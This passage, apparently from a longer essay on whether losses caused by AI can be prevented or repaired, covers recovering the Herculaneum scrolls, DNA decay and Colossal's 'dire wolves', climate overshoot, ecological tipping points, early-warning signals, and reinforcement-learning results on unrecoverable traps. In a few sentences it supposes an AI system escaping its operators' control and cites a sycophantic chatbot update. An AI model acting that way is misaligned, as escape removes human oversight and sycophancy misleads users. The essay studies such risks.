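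This is a good example of what optimists have in mind, since better knowledge reversed a loss that had looked final. But the writing had been there all along. According to the Vesuvius Challenge, people tried to unroll PHerc. 1667 several times between the nineteenth century and the 1980s and ruined the outside of the scroll. It once stood 19 to 24 cm tall, and only a core of about 8 cm survives. Angelotti and colleagues could read only the lower parts of about 22 columns. These premature attempts to recover the text did damage that no scanner can reverse, so anyone counting on future technology has a strong reason to leave the remains alone until it arrives.

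### Extinct species and the decay of DNA

An extinct species leaves a partial record of itself in its bones, and the record decays. In *The half-life of DNA in bone* (2012), Allentoft and colleagues measured how fast, using 158 bones of moa, the extinct flightless birds of New Zealand. At the sites' average temperature of about 13 °C, each link in a DNA strand had roughly a 5.5 in a million chance of breaking each year. The probability that a stretch of L bases, the units of the genetic code, is still whole after t years is therefore about

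e^(−0.0000055 × L × t)

This gives a half-life of 521 years for the 242-base stretch they measured. The table applies the same formula to other ages and a shorter stretch.

| Age of the bone | Chance that 30 bases are intact | Chance that 242 bases are intact |
|---|---|---|
| 521 years | 92% | 50% |
| 12,000 years | 14% | About 1 in 9 million |
| 100,000 years | About 1 in 15 million | Effectively zero |

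A bone starts with an enormous number of copies of the genome, so researchers can often piece a sequence together from short overlapping fragments. Cold also helps preserve DNA. Allentoft and colleagues predicted that a 30-base stretch would have a half-life of 158,000 years at −5 °C. This figure is an average, and age explained only about two-fifths of the variation in preservation among their bones.

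Odenbaugh, Slater and Lean (2023), in *Philosophy and ethics of de-extinction*, cite this work for the claim that information can't be recovered from DNA older than about 1.5 million years. That limit was already too low, because in 2022 Kjær and colleagues had described DNA about two million years old from frozen ground in Greenland. Optimists expect surprises of this kind. But the last dinosaurs other than birds died 66 million years ago. Even at a constant −5 °C, that is more than 400 half-lives for a 30-base stretch, and no improvement in laboratory methods could make a completely degraded sequence readable.

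Dire wolves, large American predators that died out some 12,000 years ago, left usable DNA. In April 2025 the company Colossal Biosciences announced that it had brought them back. According to Live Science's *'Our animals are gray wolves'*, Colossal's scientists compared DNA from dire wolf fossils with that of grey wolves and made 20 edits to 14 genes in grey wolf cells, changing traits such as hair colour and body size. They put the edited DNA into egg cells, domestic dogs carried the resulting embryos, and three pups survived.

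The grey wolf genome has about 2.4 billion bases, according to the University of Sydney (2025). If the grey wolf and dire wolf genomes are 99.5 per cent identical, as Colossal has said, they differ in about 12 million places. The company made 20 edits, or roughly one for every 600,000 differences. Many of those differences probably have no effect, so the raw count exaggerates the gap. Still, Colossal's chief scientist, Beth Shapiro, has described the animals as grey wolves with 20 edits and said that nobody can bring back something identical to a lost species. The company maintains that they are dire wolves, arguing that species are a human construct.

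Specialists on wild dogs, wolves and foxes at the International Union for Conservation of Nature (IUCN) rejected the claim. The IUCN SSC Canid Specialist Group's *Conservation perspectives on gene editing in wild canids* (2025) concludes that the pups are neither dire wolves nor adequate stand-ins for them. The specialists found no evidence that the pups resemble dire wolves in ways that set them apart from grey wolves. They added that the mammoths and giant ground sloths that dire wolves hunted are extinct, and that grey wolves now fill the niche.

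Colossal has since produced two more pups. National Geographic's *What a New Litter of ‘Dire Wolves’ Reveals About the Future* (2026) reports that all five animals descend from two male grey wolves, but the company's chief animal officer would ideally like 50 founders. The only outwardly female animal has no working ovaries. Colossal wants a population that can breed naturally but intends to keep it on reserves.

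Odenbaugh and colleagues distinguish *resurrecting* a species (bringing back the same one) from *recreating* it (making organisms very like it). Some philosophers think resurrection is impossible because a species is a continuous lineage, which extinction breaks. Odenbaugh and colleagues reply that a child conceived by in vitro fertilization is still human, and that a laboratory could similarly provide the causal link between old mammoths and new ones. If they are right, there is no philosophical barrier to bringing back a true dire wolf. AI that could work out what millions of genetic differences do would bring that goal much closer, but Colossal's pups are at best a first step towards recreation.

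### Cooling the climate after an overshoot

Undoing carbon dioxide emissions doesn't require recovering lost information, because the molecules are interchangeable. Removing a tonne from the air makes up for emitting a tonne, at least in its effect on the air. This matters for *overshoot*, in which the world warms past an agreed limit, such as 1.5 °C above pre-industrial temperatures, and people later lower the temperature by removing more carbon dioxide than they emit.

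The main obstacle is scale. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change estimates that each tenth of a degree of cooling requires a net removal of about 220 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide. Reversing 0.3 °C would therefore mean removing about 660 billion tonnes, more than sixteen years of emissions at the present rate of roughly 40 billion tonnes a year. In *Overconfidence in climate overshoot* (2024), Schleussner and colleagues argue that the world may need several hundred billion tonnes of removal capacity just in case the climate warms more than expected. They doubt that cost, technology and competing uses of land will allow that much. Better AI might lower the cost by finding cheaper materials or processes, but removal would still require building and powering the plants.

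Successful cooling would restore the average global temperature but leave other changes in place. Schleussner and colleagues find that seas would continue to rise for centuries after temperatures began to fall, because deep water and ice sheets respond slowly. The eventual rise would be smaller than if temperatures only levelled off, but people from a flooded island could still have nowhere to return to. Regional climates might also differ from those of a world that never overshot, even at the same global temperature. A species that died out during the hot decades would stay extinct, and reviving it would again raise the problem of its DNA.

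### What later knowledge cannot supply

The Herculaneum scrolls show a limit to what AI could recover. A gap of 20 letters in a Greek text could hold 24²⁰ sequences, or about 4 × 10²⁷. Grammar and context rule out nearly all of them, but if a thousand sensible readings remain and no other copy exists, better reasoning can't determine which one is correct. A more capable AI would write a more convincing guess, which readers would find harder to tell from the original.

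Physical laws would prevent even an advanced AI from recovering some lost information, although an optimist might appeal to the view of many physicists that the basic laws of nature never destroy information. If that view is right, the smoke and light from a burning book still carry faint traces of its text, but some of that light has left the Earth and nobody can overtake it. Deutsch's principle doesn't help here because it covers only changes that the laws of nature permit. Amodei also counts physical laws among the limits on what intelligence can achieve, and gives the example that pudding doesn't unstir.

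The loss of particular individuals is the most important case. A clone of a dead woman would have her genes but none of her memories. Odenbaugh and colleagues discuss whether humans owe it to woolly mammoths to bring them back, and grant that this would do nothing for the animals that hunters killed. They consider this irrelevant because they think extinction harms the species. But if an AI system's mistake kills somebody, it matters a great deal that a clone would do nothing for the person who died.

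Even a successful repair can fail to restore most of what surrounded the thing that was lost. Passenger pigeons lived in flocks of up to billions of birds and relied in the breeding season on beech nuts, which the environmental network MAHB says are now in very short supply. A laboratory could hatch a pigeon from edited cells, but it would have no older birds to show it where to fly. Odenbaugh and colleagues answer that conservationists already accept something similar. The wolves they released in Yellowstone did not descend from the park's lost packs, yet people still count them as wolves. The comparison is fair up to a point, but those wolves had grown up among other wolves. Human cultures face the same difficulty, because recordings may let people learn a dead language without bringing back the community that spoke it.

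### Who would direct the repair

People who ask for a repair have to specify what should come back, and their description will usually be incomplete. A wolf's coat colour and body size are easy to measure, but how it hunts is much harder to measure and in this case unknown. A repair objective is therefore also a proxy, and it leaves some attributes out. An AI system told to restore a forest might plant whatever raises tree cover fastest and crowd out the surviving undergrowth, so the repair would need a working correction loop too.

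The optimistic argument is partly circular. It holds that people should worry less about permanent damage from badly directed AI because well-directed AI will repair it. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei acknowledges that the good future in his earlier essay is one in which civilization had already dealt with the risks. His forecast describes what AI could do for people who have solved the problem of directing it, but gives no reason to think they will solve it.

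Relying on advanced AI to repair losses is not circular in every case. Suppose there is a 90 per cent chance that advanced AI will be well directed, and that it could then repair nine losses in ten. A wetland that developers drain today would have about an 81 per cent chance of repair. That figure is too high for damage done by an AI system that escaped its operators' control, because the escape is evidence that people can't direct such systems. If nobody ever regains control, people can't order a repair.

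Some repairs also require very little trust in the AI. The network that found ink in the scrolls had one narrow task, and researchers could compare its output with ink they could see. People could build many such tools without first working out how to direct a general AI agent. These tools would help with damage that people can describe and check, which includes much of what the correction loop already handles well. They would offer little help against human extinction, the loss that most worries Yudkowsky and MIRI, because nobody would be left to use them.

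### Whether expecting repair makes people careless

Economists use the term *moral hazard* when people take more risks because they are protected against a loss. For example, a driver with full insurance may park carelessly. People who expect future AI to repair damage might likewise do less to prevent it.

Taking future repair into account can be sensible. Suppose a government would have to spend 30 to protect a wetland. If it does nothing, the loss will cost 100 without repair, or 10 with it, counting both the repair work and the harm in the meantime. Doing nothing is cheaper on average only if the chance of repair is above about 78 per cent. If the repair and interim harm together cost 40, protection is better even when repair is certain. However, officials may overestimate the chance of repair, or save the 30 themselves and leave later generations to bear the loss.

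In April 2025, within days of Colossal's dire wolf announcement, US Interior Secretary Doug Burgum told staff that people upset about losing a species now had an opportunity to bring it back. "Pick your favorite species and call up Colossal", he said, as Salon (2025) reported. On the day of the announcement, his department had sent the White House a proposal to remove the word "harm" from what the rules forbid people to do to endangered species. The department has since rescinded its definition of harm.

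That sequence doesn't show that de-extinction caused the change. In the Department of the Interior's *Trump Administration Finalizes Endangered Species Act Regulation Reform*, which covers related rules, Burgum complained of higher costs, lost competitiveness and how few species leave the protected list. He may simply have used the promise of repair as a convenient extra argument. The canid specialists had warned of something similar when they wrote that talk of reversing extinction could make conservation seem less urgent.

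Defenders of repair technology can cite evidence that the public is less easily swayed. According to News Arena India, most studies of carbon capture and similar technologies find that they don't reduce public support for cutting emissions. It also describes the first such study of de-extinction, an online experiment in which 363 Americans judged whether it was acceptable to let a species die out. The promise of bringing the species back later didn't make them more accepting. This is reassuring about public opinion, but the participants had nothing to gain from the extinction, unlike a company that wants to build on the habitat.

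Other replies concern what people would lose by refusing to develop repairs. *Ethical Analysis of the Application of Assisted Reproduction Technologies in Biodiversity Conservation*, which discusses efforts to save the white rhinoceros, warns that objections to technological fixes are often reasonable as calls for caution but implausible as a case against every new technique. *De-extinction technology and its application to conservation* adds that the prospect of a returning species can interest people who normally ignore conservation and give them a reason to protect its habitat.

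The best way to prepare for repair may be to save information before a loss. In June 2026 Colossal Biosciences, a de-extinction company, and the US Fish and Wildlife Service announced a plan to freeze cells and sequence DNA from all of the more than 2,300 species that US law lists as endangered or threatened. Ben Lamm, the company's chief executive, said that once a species is lost, the knowledge in it "disappears forever". Frozen cells would give a future laboratory far more to work with than a fossil does, but they would not preserve a habitat or anything that animals learn from their parents. The Department of the Interior's *Interior Announces New Partnership to Advance Conservation of Imperiled Species* describes the agreement as a complement to existing conservation tools and notes that it commits no federal money.

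## Whether permanent damage can be seen before it happens

The correction loop can prevent permanent damage only if people notice harm while they can still reverse it. That is easy enough when damage grows in step with its cause, as litter does on a beach. But some systems change little as pressure on them builds, then collapse quickly and don't recover when the pressure eases. How far a supervisor can rely on a timely warning depends on how common such systems are and whether they give any sign before they collapse.

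### Why the way back differs from the way down

One short equation produces this behaviour:

dx/dt = m + x − x³

Here x is the condition of the system, such as the clarity of a lake, and higher is better. The zero point is arbitrary, so a negative x means a murky lake. Outside conditions are represented by m, which falls as, say, more fertilizer washes in. The system rests wherever dx/dt, the rate of change of x, is zero.

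When m is 0, the lake can rest at x = 1 (clear) or x = −1 (murky). It can also balance at x = 0, but any push sends it to one side, like a ball on a hilltop. As m falls, the clear resting point moves down and the unstable point moves up, until they meet at an x of about 0.58 when m reaches −0.385. Below that value of m, the clear state no longer exists, and x falls to about −1.15. That value is a *tipping point*, a threshold past which a system moves by its own dynamics into a different stable state.

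The murky state disappears only when m rises above +0.385. Between the two thresholds the lake can be in either state, depending on its history, a property called *hysteresis*. Returning m to the value at which the lake changed state doesn't change it back, because the reverse change has a different threshold.

Suppose a supervisor notices the trouble when m is −0.40 and the lake has already settled at −1.16. She brings m back to −0.30, where the lake used to rest at a healthy 0.79, but the lake only improves to −1.13. Although m was only 0.015 past the first threshold, she has to raise it by nearly 0.8 from −0.40 to get past the second.

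She could also act on x directly. With m at −0.30 the hilltop is at 0.34, so a single effort that lifts x above 0.34 is enough, and x then rises the rest of the way by itself. Hysteresis means that removing the cause of a loss may not be enough to reverse it, though the loss can still be reversible. Revising an objective usually only removes the cause.

### Lakes, cod and corals

Shallow lakes are the best-studied real case. *Catastrophic shifts in ecosystems* (Scheffer, Carpenter and colleagues, 2001) explains that underwater plants keep a lake clear by taking up nutrients, holding down the sediment and sheltering the tiny animals that eat algae. Clear water also helps the plants grow. Rising nutrient levels hardly affect the water's clarity until the plants die back. Fish then keep the lake murky by stirring up the mud and eating the animals that eat algae. In Lake Veluwe in the Netherlands,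 the plants collapsed in the late 1960s and early 1970s as phosphorus rose. People gradually reduced the phosphorus, but the plants did not return until the 1990s, when phosphorus was well below the level at which they had vanished.

The review includes a minimal model of this process:

dx/dt = a − bx + r·xᵖ/(xᵖ + hᵖ)

This time x is something unwanted, the nutrients held in algae. Nutrients flow in at rate a and leave at rate bx, and the last term is recycling within the lake, which rises steeply as x nears h. If b, r and h are all 1 and p is 8, the lake turns murky when the inflow passes 0.66 and clears only when the inflow drops below 0.39. If nutrients leave the lake a third more slowly, it stays murky even when the inflow stops. Managers then need a different remedy, such as temporarily removing most of the fish, which whole-lake experiments have shown can return a lake to a lasting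 clear state if the nutrient level isn't too high.

Newfoundland's northern cod took much longer to recover. Catches peaked at 810,000 tonnes in 1968, the stock collapsed in the early 1990s, and Canada imposed a moratorium in 1992. Fishing has killed fewer than 5 per cent of the older fish each year since 2004, but the commercial fishery did not reopen until 2024. The Canadian Science Advisory Secretariat's *NAFO Divisions 2J3KL Northern Cod (Gadus morhua) Stock Assessment to 2026* (2026) estimates the spawning stock at 542,000 tonnes, up from 338,000 two years earlier, and puts the probability that it is in the official "Healthy Zone" at 70 per cent.

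The cod stayed scarce for three decades after Canada removed most of the fishing, which looks like hysteresis, but their living conditions had also changed. The sea was extremely cold around the time of the collapse, and capelin, the small fish that cod eat, crashed in 1991 and still haven't regained their old numbers. Between 1992 and 1994, natural causes alone reached a level that would kill about nine in ten older cod in a year. The cod may have declined and then increased as these conditions worsened and improved, without ever being caught in a second stable state.

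The recovery is also somewhat weaker than the label suggests. The Secretariat acknowledges that scientists have lowered the stock's benchmarks, so its status has tended to improve by more than the growth in biomass justifies. The catch limit rose from 18,000 tonnes in 2024 to 59,000 in 2026, according to SeafoodSource's *Canada increases Northern cod quota by 55 percent*, and the conservation group Oceans North (2026) doubts that this is sustainable. The Secretariat projects a 21 per cent chance that the stock shrinks by 2029 with no fishing, and a 53 per cent chance if total removals are twice those authorized for 2025.

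Warm-water corals may already be past their threshold. Global Tipping Points' *Case Studies*, which summarizes the Global Tipping Points Report 2025, puts that threshold at 1.2 °C of global warming, within a range of 1 to 1.5 °C. It gives reefs a more than 99 per cent chance of tipping if warming levels off at 1.5 °C. Long-term warming is now about 1.4 °C. Engadget's *We just crossed an ominous global warming threshold* (2026) reported that a powerful El Niño, the warm phase of a natural climate cycle, helped push warming in November 2026 to a preliminary 2.05 °C. The coral specialists want warming brought back below 1.2 °C and eventually to 1 °C, which would take carbon removal as well as deep emission cuts.

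*Marine heatwaves are closing the window for coral reef recovery* (2026), an announcement by the Global Coral Reef Monitoring Network (GCRMN), reports that average hard coral cover worldwide fell from 30.2 per cent in 1980–2009 to 27.3 per cent in 2020–2024. Someone watching only this average would see a mild decline, even though specialists believe that reefs are passing a tipping point.

One reason is that reefs don't all tip together. *Warm Water Coral Reef Chapter Q&A* (McField, Pearce-Kelly and Roman-Cuesta, 2025) calls the tipping "a process" and says that not everything is lost. David Obura, who chairs the UN's expert panel on biodiversity, warned in The Straits Times' *El Nino a ‘terrifying’ threat to coral reefs* (2026) that reefs within a region could collapse suddenly, and said nobody knows whether that will happen in thirty years or this year.

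Reefs in the Maldives also regained much of their coral after severe bleaching, in which overheated corals expel the algae that feed them, so they were evidently not stuck in a bad state. Coral cover fell from 44.9 per cent in 1997 to 7.3 per cent in 2000. Maldives Independent's *As El Niño builds, Maldivian reefs are running out of time* recounts that it was back to 35.5 per cent by 2015, although bleaching had changed the mix of species.

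Reefs may not have enough time to recover before the next bleaching. Global bleaching events now come every five or six years, and the world has lost between 6.5 and 9.9 per cent of its coral in each. Reefs regained about 6 per cent between 2017 and 2019. If every round brought an 8 per cent loss and a 6 per cent gain, each would leave about 2.5 per cent less coral than the one before, even if reefs never crossed a threshold. By December 2026 the World Meteorological Organization was forecasting more marine heatwaves across the Pacific, according to *Super El Niño could bleach Pacific coral reefs* (Ilanko, 2026).

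### Signals that a collapse is near

An attribute's fluctuations may be a better guide than its level to how close it is to collapse. Weather, disease and chance constantly knock a system away from its resting point. The forces that pull it back are strong far from a threshold but weaken near it, so the system takes longer to recover. Ecologists call this slower recovery *critical slowing down*.

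Slower recovery raises the variance of the data, because each disturbance is still fading when the next arrives and their effects add up. It also raises the *autocorrelation*, meaning that each reading resembles the one before it more closely. The table shows these effects for the lake equation, assuming small random disturbances of constant strength and readings one unit of time apart. Recovery time is how long a small disturbance takes to shrink to 37 per cent of its original size.

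| m | Condition (x) | Recovery time | Variance, relative to the first row | Autocorrelation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.14 |
| −0.20 | 0.88 | 0.8 | 1.5 | 0.27 |
| −0.30 | 0.79 | 1.2 | 2.3 | 0.43 |
| −0.35 | 0.71 | 1.9 | 3.8 | 0.59 |
| −0.38 | 0.63 | 5.3 | 10.5 | 0.83 |

By the time m reaches −0.30, the lake's condition has fallen by about a fifth and its variance has more than doubled. Much larger changes come later, when the lake is close to permanent damage.

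Such signals have worked in at least two experiments on whole lakes. In *Early Warnings of Regime Shifts*, Carpenter and colleagues (2011) gradually added predatory fish to a lake to overturn its food web. Comparing it with an undisturbed lake nearby, they saw warning signs more than a year before the change was complete. In *Reversal of a cyanobacterial bloom in response to early warnings*, Pace and colleagues (2017) tested whether a warning could come early enough to be useful. They fertilized a lake until its indicators crossed limits set in advance, then stopped. The algae declined, while a lake they kept fertilizing had a large bloom. This correction loop worked as intended, but the researchers knew what change to expect, measured the right indicators and could stop the cause immediately.

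Ordinary monitoring data have given much poorer results. *Early warning signals have limited applicability to empirical lake data* (O'Brien, Deb and colleagues, 2023) tested a range of indicators on plankton records from nine lakes, using 44 series that led up to an abrupt shift and 242 that didn't. Most indicators did no better than chance, even though the researchers chose the data preparation that gave the most correct predictions for the lakes that shifted. Indicators that combined several species did slightly better, and a machine-learning model trained to recognize tipping points did badly. The records were short, with a median of 17 years, but few supervisors will have better ones.

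One problem is false alarms. The review *Early Warning Signals in Ecological Time-Series* (Alvarez-Martinez and Miramontes, 2026) reports that recovery also slows before some smooth, harmless changes. *Systematically false positives in early warning signal analysis* (Jäger and Füllsack, 2019) identifies whole classes of systems that always give the signals and never tip. The share of alarms that are false grows when few attributes are approaching a threshold. Suppose that one in twenty of the attributes a supervisor watches is approaching one, and that her test catches 80 per cent of those but also goes off for 20 per cent of the rest. Only about one alarm in six will then be real.

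The indicators can also give no warning before a collapse. A storm or an epidemic can throw a system over the hilltop while the valley is still fairly deep, so there is no slowing in recovery to detect. In some models recovery even speeds up before a collapse, because the valley gets narrower instead of flatter. Alvarez-Martinez and Miramontes recommend treating the indicators as rough evidence that resilience is changing, since they don't give the date or size of any collapse.

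### When the speed of change does the damage

A system can also collapse because its conditions change faster than it can follow, even if it could live with every one of those conditions. Let y be the gap between a system and the conditions it is adjusting to, and let r be the speed at which those conditions move:

dy/dt = y² − 1 + r

When r is 0, the system rests at y = −1. When r is 0.9, it lags but keeps up, resting at about y = −0.32. When r is 1.1, the right-hand side is always positive, so there is no resting point and the gap grows without limit. Yet if the conditions stopped changing before the gap grew too large, the system would settle again.

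A supervisor who checks only whether the final conditions are tolerable will miss this danger. If the pace rises gradually, recovery slows in the usual way and she may get a warning. If the pace jumps from 0 to 1.1, she gets none, because the system was recovering well until the jump. Such jumps are easy to make in software, as with OpenAI's sycophantic update.

### Surviving a brief overshoot

A system can sometimes recover after crossing a tipping point. Just past that point, the forces on it are still nearly balanced, so it drifts slowly at first. In the lake equation, if m drops to −0.40 and stays there, x takes about 19 units of time to pass the point where the clear state used to be, whereas at m = 0 the lake recovers from a small disturbance in half a unit. If conditions improve during the drift, the lake returns to the clear state.

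Ritchie, Karabacak and Sieber (2017), in *Inverse-square law between time and amplitude for crossing tipping thresholds*, worked out how long such an excursion can last. If R is the furthest distance past the threshold and t the time spent beyond it, the border between safety and collapse has the form

R × t² = constant

The constant depends on the system. For the lake equation, it is about 2.3 if m dips and recovers along a smooth curve. A dip to −0.40 therefore causes no permanent damage if it lasts less than about 12 units, but a dip four times as far past the threshold has to end within about 6 units. *Constraining safe and unsafe overshoots in saddle-node bifurcations* (2024) gives the same relation for shallow overshoots, and notes that global warming may carry the ice sheets of Greenland and Antarctica past their thresholds at least temporarily. With random disturbances, the limit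 is no longer sharp, and the probability of permanent damage changes gradually across it.

In a later paper in *Nature* in 2021, Ritchie and other co-authors applied this reasoning to the climate. A slow system such as an ice sheet can tolerate a longer overshoot than a fast one. McField and colleagues likewise say that avoiding irreversible coral loss depends on both the level and the duration of the temperature overshoot.

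This is the most encouraging result for the correction loop, because it means a supervisor who notices a problem late can still prevent permanent damage. She must control the cause and reverse it before the system settles, which the woman at the lake failed to do. *A Criterion for Safe Overshoot in Coupled Tipping Systems* (2026) derives a similar condition for a fast system pushed past its threshold by another tipping system, but there the supervisor may have no way to reverse the push.

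### How common thresholds are

Sceptics think researchers have overstated the importance of thresholds. *Thresholds for ecological responses to global change do not emerge from empirical data* (Hillebrand et al., 2020) pooled 36 meta-analyses with more than 4,600 measured effects of environmental pressures on natural communities, and rarely found a threshold. Effects mostly became larger and more variable as the pressure increased.

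Lakes, the supposed textbook case, give the sceptics some support. O'Brien and colleagues looked separately at the plant and animal plankton in their nine lakes and classed only four of the eighteen records as true tipping, with matching breaks over time and against environmental conditions. Several other records changed abruptly, but an abrupt cause can produce such a change without tipping. Scheffer and colleagues had themselves warned in 2001 that neither a large shift nor a feedback proves that two stable states exist. The best cases for two stable states combine repeated shifts, a known mechanism and a model that fits both.

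Kopp and colleagues (2024), in *‘Tipping points’ confuse and can distract from urgent climate action*, object to the term "tipping point" because people now use it for ice sheets, new technologies and failing democracies, which work in very different ways. They also argue that uncertain, abstract thresholds are a poor basis for setting goals or prompting action. A government might, for example, treat everything short of the threshold as safe, or give up once the threshold is crossed.

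These criticisms justify doubt about any particular claim of a tipping point, but not the assumption that none exists. Hillebrand and colleagues also found, using simulated data, that modest random variation was enough to hide thresholds that were present. Variation in a supervisor's own records could hide a threshold in much the same way. Smooth decline can also be irreversible, as when a species dwindles at a steady rate until it is extinct.

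### Waiting until a decline becomes a problem

Suppose a supervisor sees an attribute declining and plans to act when it has lost half its value. If the attribute responds smoothly and reversibly, the harm is limited to the loss so far and the time needed to repair it. If it behaves like the lake, the plan fails completely, because the clear state vanishes when x has fallen by only 42 per cent and she acts only once the collapse is under way.

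She can't easily tell which case she is in. At m values of −0.1, −0.2 and −0.3, the lake has lost 5, 12 and 21 per cent, which looks like an ordinary decline that is speeding up slightly. If she acts at 20 per cent instead, m has just under 0.1 left to fall. With m falling by 0.01 a month, she has nearly ten months to find the cause, agree on a remedy and carry it out. If a new release makes m fall by 0.05 a month, she has about two months. A sensible trigger depends on how bad things have become, how fast conditions are changing and how long her organization takes to respond.

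Scheffer and colleagues advise managers to focus on the slow changes that make a system fragile, such as the build-up of nutrients, because they can measure and alter them. Managers usually cannot control events like storms that set off a collapse. For a recommender, this would mean tracking how much of people's time it takes up, or how many of their other contacts have lapsed, before well-being falls sharply. This approach does not work for an attribute that nobody records, as OpenAI found with sycophancy.

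The company running a recommender has an advantage over a reef manager because it can return a small random group of users to the old ranking every few months and measure how long their well-being takes to recover. If each group takes longer than the last, the company has observed critical slowing down directly rather than inferring it from noise. If a group doesn't recover at all, the company learns that a rollback won't be enough, but by then everyone else who has used the new ranking for as long may not recover either. The test would also miss losses that depend on everybody at once, such as the loss of a community, because the few users returned to the old ranking would find that the other members had left.

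## Whether a learning system can avoid traps it has never met

A *trap* is a state or set of states with permanently poor results that no sequence of actions can escape. A lake close to collapse may fluctuate more than usual, but a trap may give no warning. It can be one step away from a state in which everything is going well, and a system that learns only by trial and error discovers it only by entering it. Reinforcement learning theorists have worked out which guarantees are possible for such a system.

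### The usual assumption that every mistake is recoverable

In the standard model, a Markov decision process, the world is in one of S states and the agent chooses among A actions. The state and action determine the probabilities of each next state and each reward, which lies between 0 and 1. Researchers measure learning by *regret*, which is how much less reward the agent collects than a reference policy would, usually the best possible one. If the best policy earns 0.9 points a step and the agent collects 850 points in its first 1,000 steps, its regret is 50. Some regret is unavoidable, because the agent has to try poor actions to learn that they are poor. A good algorithm makes total regret grow more slowly than the number of steps, T, so the average regret per step shrinks toward zero.

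Jaksch, Ortner and Auer (2010), in *Near-optimal Regret Bounds for Reinforcement Learning*, proved a guarantee of this kind. Their algorithm keeps track of every model of the world that plausibly fits its data and acts on the most favourable one. If that model is right, the agent earns a high reward, and if it is wrong, the agent soon gets evidence against it. With probability at least 1 − δ, regret after T steps is at most

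34 × D × S × √(A × T × log(T/δ))

Here D is the *diameter* of the world, the longest expected travel time between any two states when the agent takes the quickest route. It appears in the bound because an experiment can put the agent in a bad region, and the agent may then need up to D steps to return. Doubling D doubles the bound. No algorithm can remove the dependence on D, because Jaksch and colleagues also proved that for any algorithm there is a world of diameter D in which expected regret is at least 0.015 × √(DSAT) over a long enough run.

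If the world contains a trap, the travel time out of it is infinite, and so is the upper bound on the agent's losses. That bound is useless, because no agent can lose more than one point per step anyway. Most other guarantees also rule out traps, by assuming either that the agent can get from every state to every other, often called *ergodicity*, or that something resets the world after each attempt. Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020) observe in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* that an ergodic world contains no real danger, since the agent can recover from every mistake. Every mistake is also recoverable in Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model of the correction loop.

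### Heaven or Hell

The "Heaven or Hell" problem in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) shows why a guarantee needs some such assumption. An agent faces two actions that it has never tried. One leads to high reward forever and the other to low reward forever, and nothing distinguishes them beforehand. The agent learns which is which by choosing one, and by then it can't change the outcome.

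Kosoy (2019), in *Delegative Reinforcement Learning*, makes a similar point with two possible worlds that differ only in which action is the trap. Before its first move, the agent has no evidence about which world it is in. If it chooses the left-hand action with probability p, it falls into the trap with probability p in one world and 1 − p in the other, so in at least one world the probability is a half or more. However much computing power the agent has, it cannot do better in the worst case than toss a coin, which on average loses half of all the reward available.

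An agent with a known safe action can avoid traps by repeating it, but without more information it can't guarantee that it will also come close to the best possible reward. Suppose the safe action gives 0.5 points a step, and a button that nobody has pressed leads either to 1 point a step forever or to nothing forever. The agent permanently loses 0.5 points a step if it never presses a good button or if it presses a bad one, and it can't tell beforehand which kind it has.

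The risk of falling into a trap grows with the number of untried actions an agent takes. If each of twenty actions has an independent 5 per cent chance of leading to a trap, an agent that tries them all has a 36 per cent chance of avoiding every trap (0.95²⁰). With a hundred such actions, the chance is 0.6 per cent. The odds improve only if surviving one attempt makes the next one safer, as with successive generations of AI.

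### Counting a trapped agent as a success

Theorists can also set a lower standard. Lattimore and Hutter (2011), in *Asymptotically Optimal Agents*, compare an agent's future reward with the most that any policy could get from the same position. An agent is *strongly asymptotically optimal* if this gap shrinks to zero in every world of a given class, and *weakly* so if the gap's average over time shrinks to zero. A weakly optimal agent can keep making serious mistakes forever, as long as the share of its time they take up shrinks to zero.

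The comparison starts from the agent's present position. Once the agent is in Hell, every policy gets the same reward, so anything it does counts as optimal. Lattimore and Hutter acknowledge this and think it unavoidable for learning algorithms in worlds with traps. *A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments* (2019) gives the extreme example of an agent that destroys itself on the first step and still counts as asymptotically optimal. If the reward is 1 in Heaven and 0 in Hell, an agent that chose Hell has a regret of T − 1 against a policy that chose Heaven, yet the asymptotic gap is zero.

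*AIXIjs* (2017) explains that an agent in an uncertain world with traps can't be asymptotically optimal unless it explores boldly enough to fall into them eventually. Cohen and colleagues proved that, for any strongly asymptotically optimal agent and any event its actions might cause, the event either happens or becomes inaccessible with probability 1. "Inaccessible" means roughly that the agent eventually stops getting recognizable chances to cause the event. If the event is the agent's own destruction, the agent ends up either destroyed or, in their word, incapacitated.

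The proof starts with an agent that has tried a course of action some number of times and then stopped. A second world could match everything the agent has observed so far, but give the maximum reward forever after one more attempt. In that world, an agent that never tries again never achieves the best possible reward, so it fails the standard. The standard applies to every world that a computer could simulate, so an agent that meets it has to try again. The same argument applies after each new attempt, so the agent must try everything infinitely often, provided that opportunities keep coming up. If each dangerous attempt carries at least a 1 per cent risk of destruction, the agent's chance of survival is below 0.7 per cent after 500 attempts and approaches zero as the attempts continue.

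The proof assumes that no course of action in the real world yields nearly maximal reward forever, since an agent that found one could stick to it and stop exploring. The event could be the agent's destruction, but it could equally be the burning of the last copy of a manuscript, so the result also applies to things the agent's operators would want to protect.

The theorem is weaker than its title suggests. It counts an agent as incapacitated even if the agent has lost only the ability to destroy itself. Cohen and colleagues argue that this would be a huge loss of capacity for an advanced agent. Their argument works for an autopilot, which can't fly a plane without being able to crash it, but is less convincing for a warehouse robot behind a sturdy barrier. Also, no computable agent is strongly asymptotically optimal across all computable worlds, so no real system fully satisfies the theorem's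 premise.

The result is better read as a reason to reject asymptotic optimality as a standard than as a forecast. One of the three researchers recalls wondering as a child whether he could fly if he jumped from high enough. He never tried it, and it bothered him that he might be missing a great opportunity. He was right not to jump, even though an asymptotically optimal agent would eventually have had to try it.

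### Prior knowledge and pessimism

Designers can let an agent stop exploring. A Bayesian agent assigns a probability to each possible world and maximizes expected reward, so it can conclude that another experiment would lower its expected reward. Cohen and colleagues give an example in which a safe action always yields a reward of 0.5. A second action yields nothing until some unknown date and 1 from then on, but there is an even chance that the date never comes. For an agent that discounts the future by 10 per cent a step, trying the second action once at the start is worth 0.5875, compared with 0.5 for never trying it. If an attempt at step 100 still yields nothing, the chance that the action will ever yield a reward is down to 1 in 103, and a further attempt is worth at most 0.46, so the agent does better to stop trying it.

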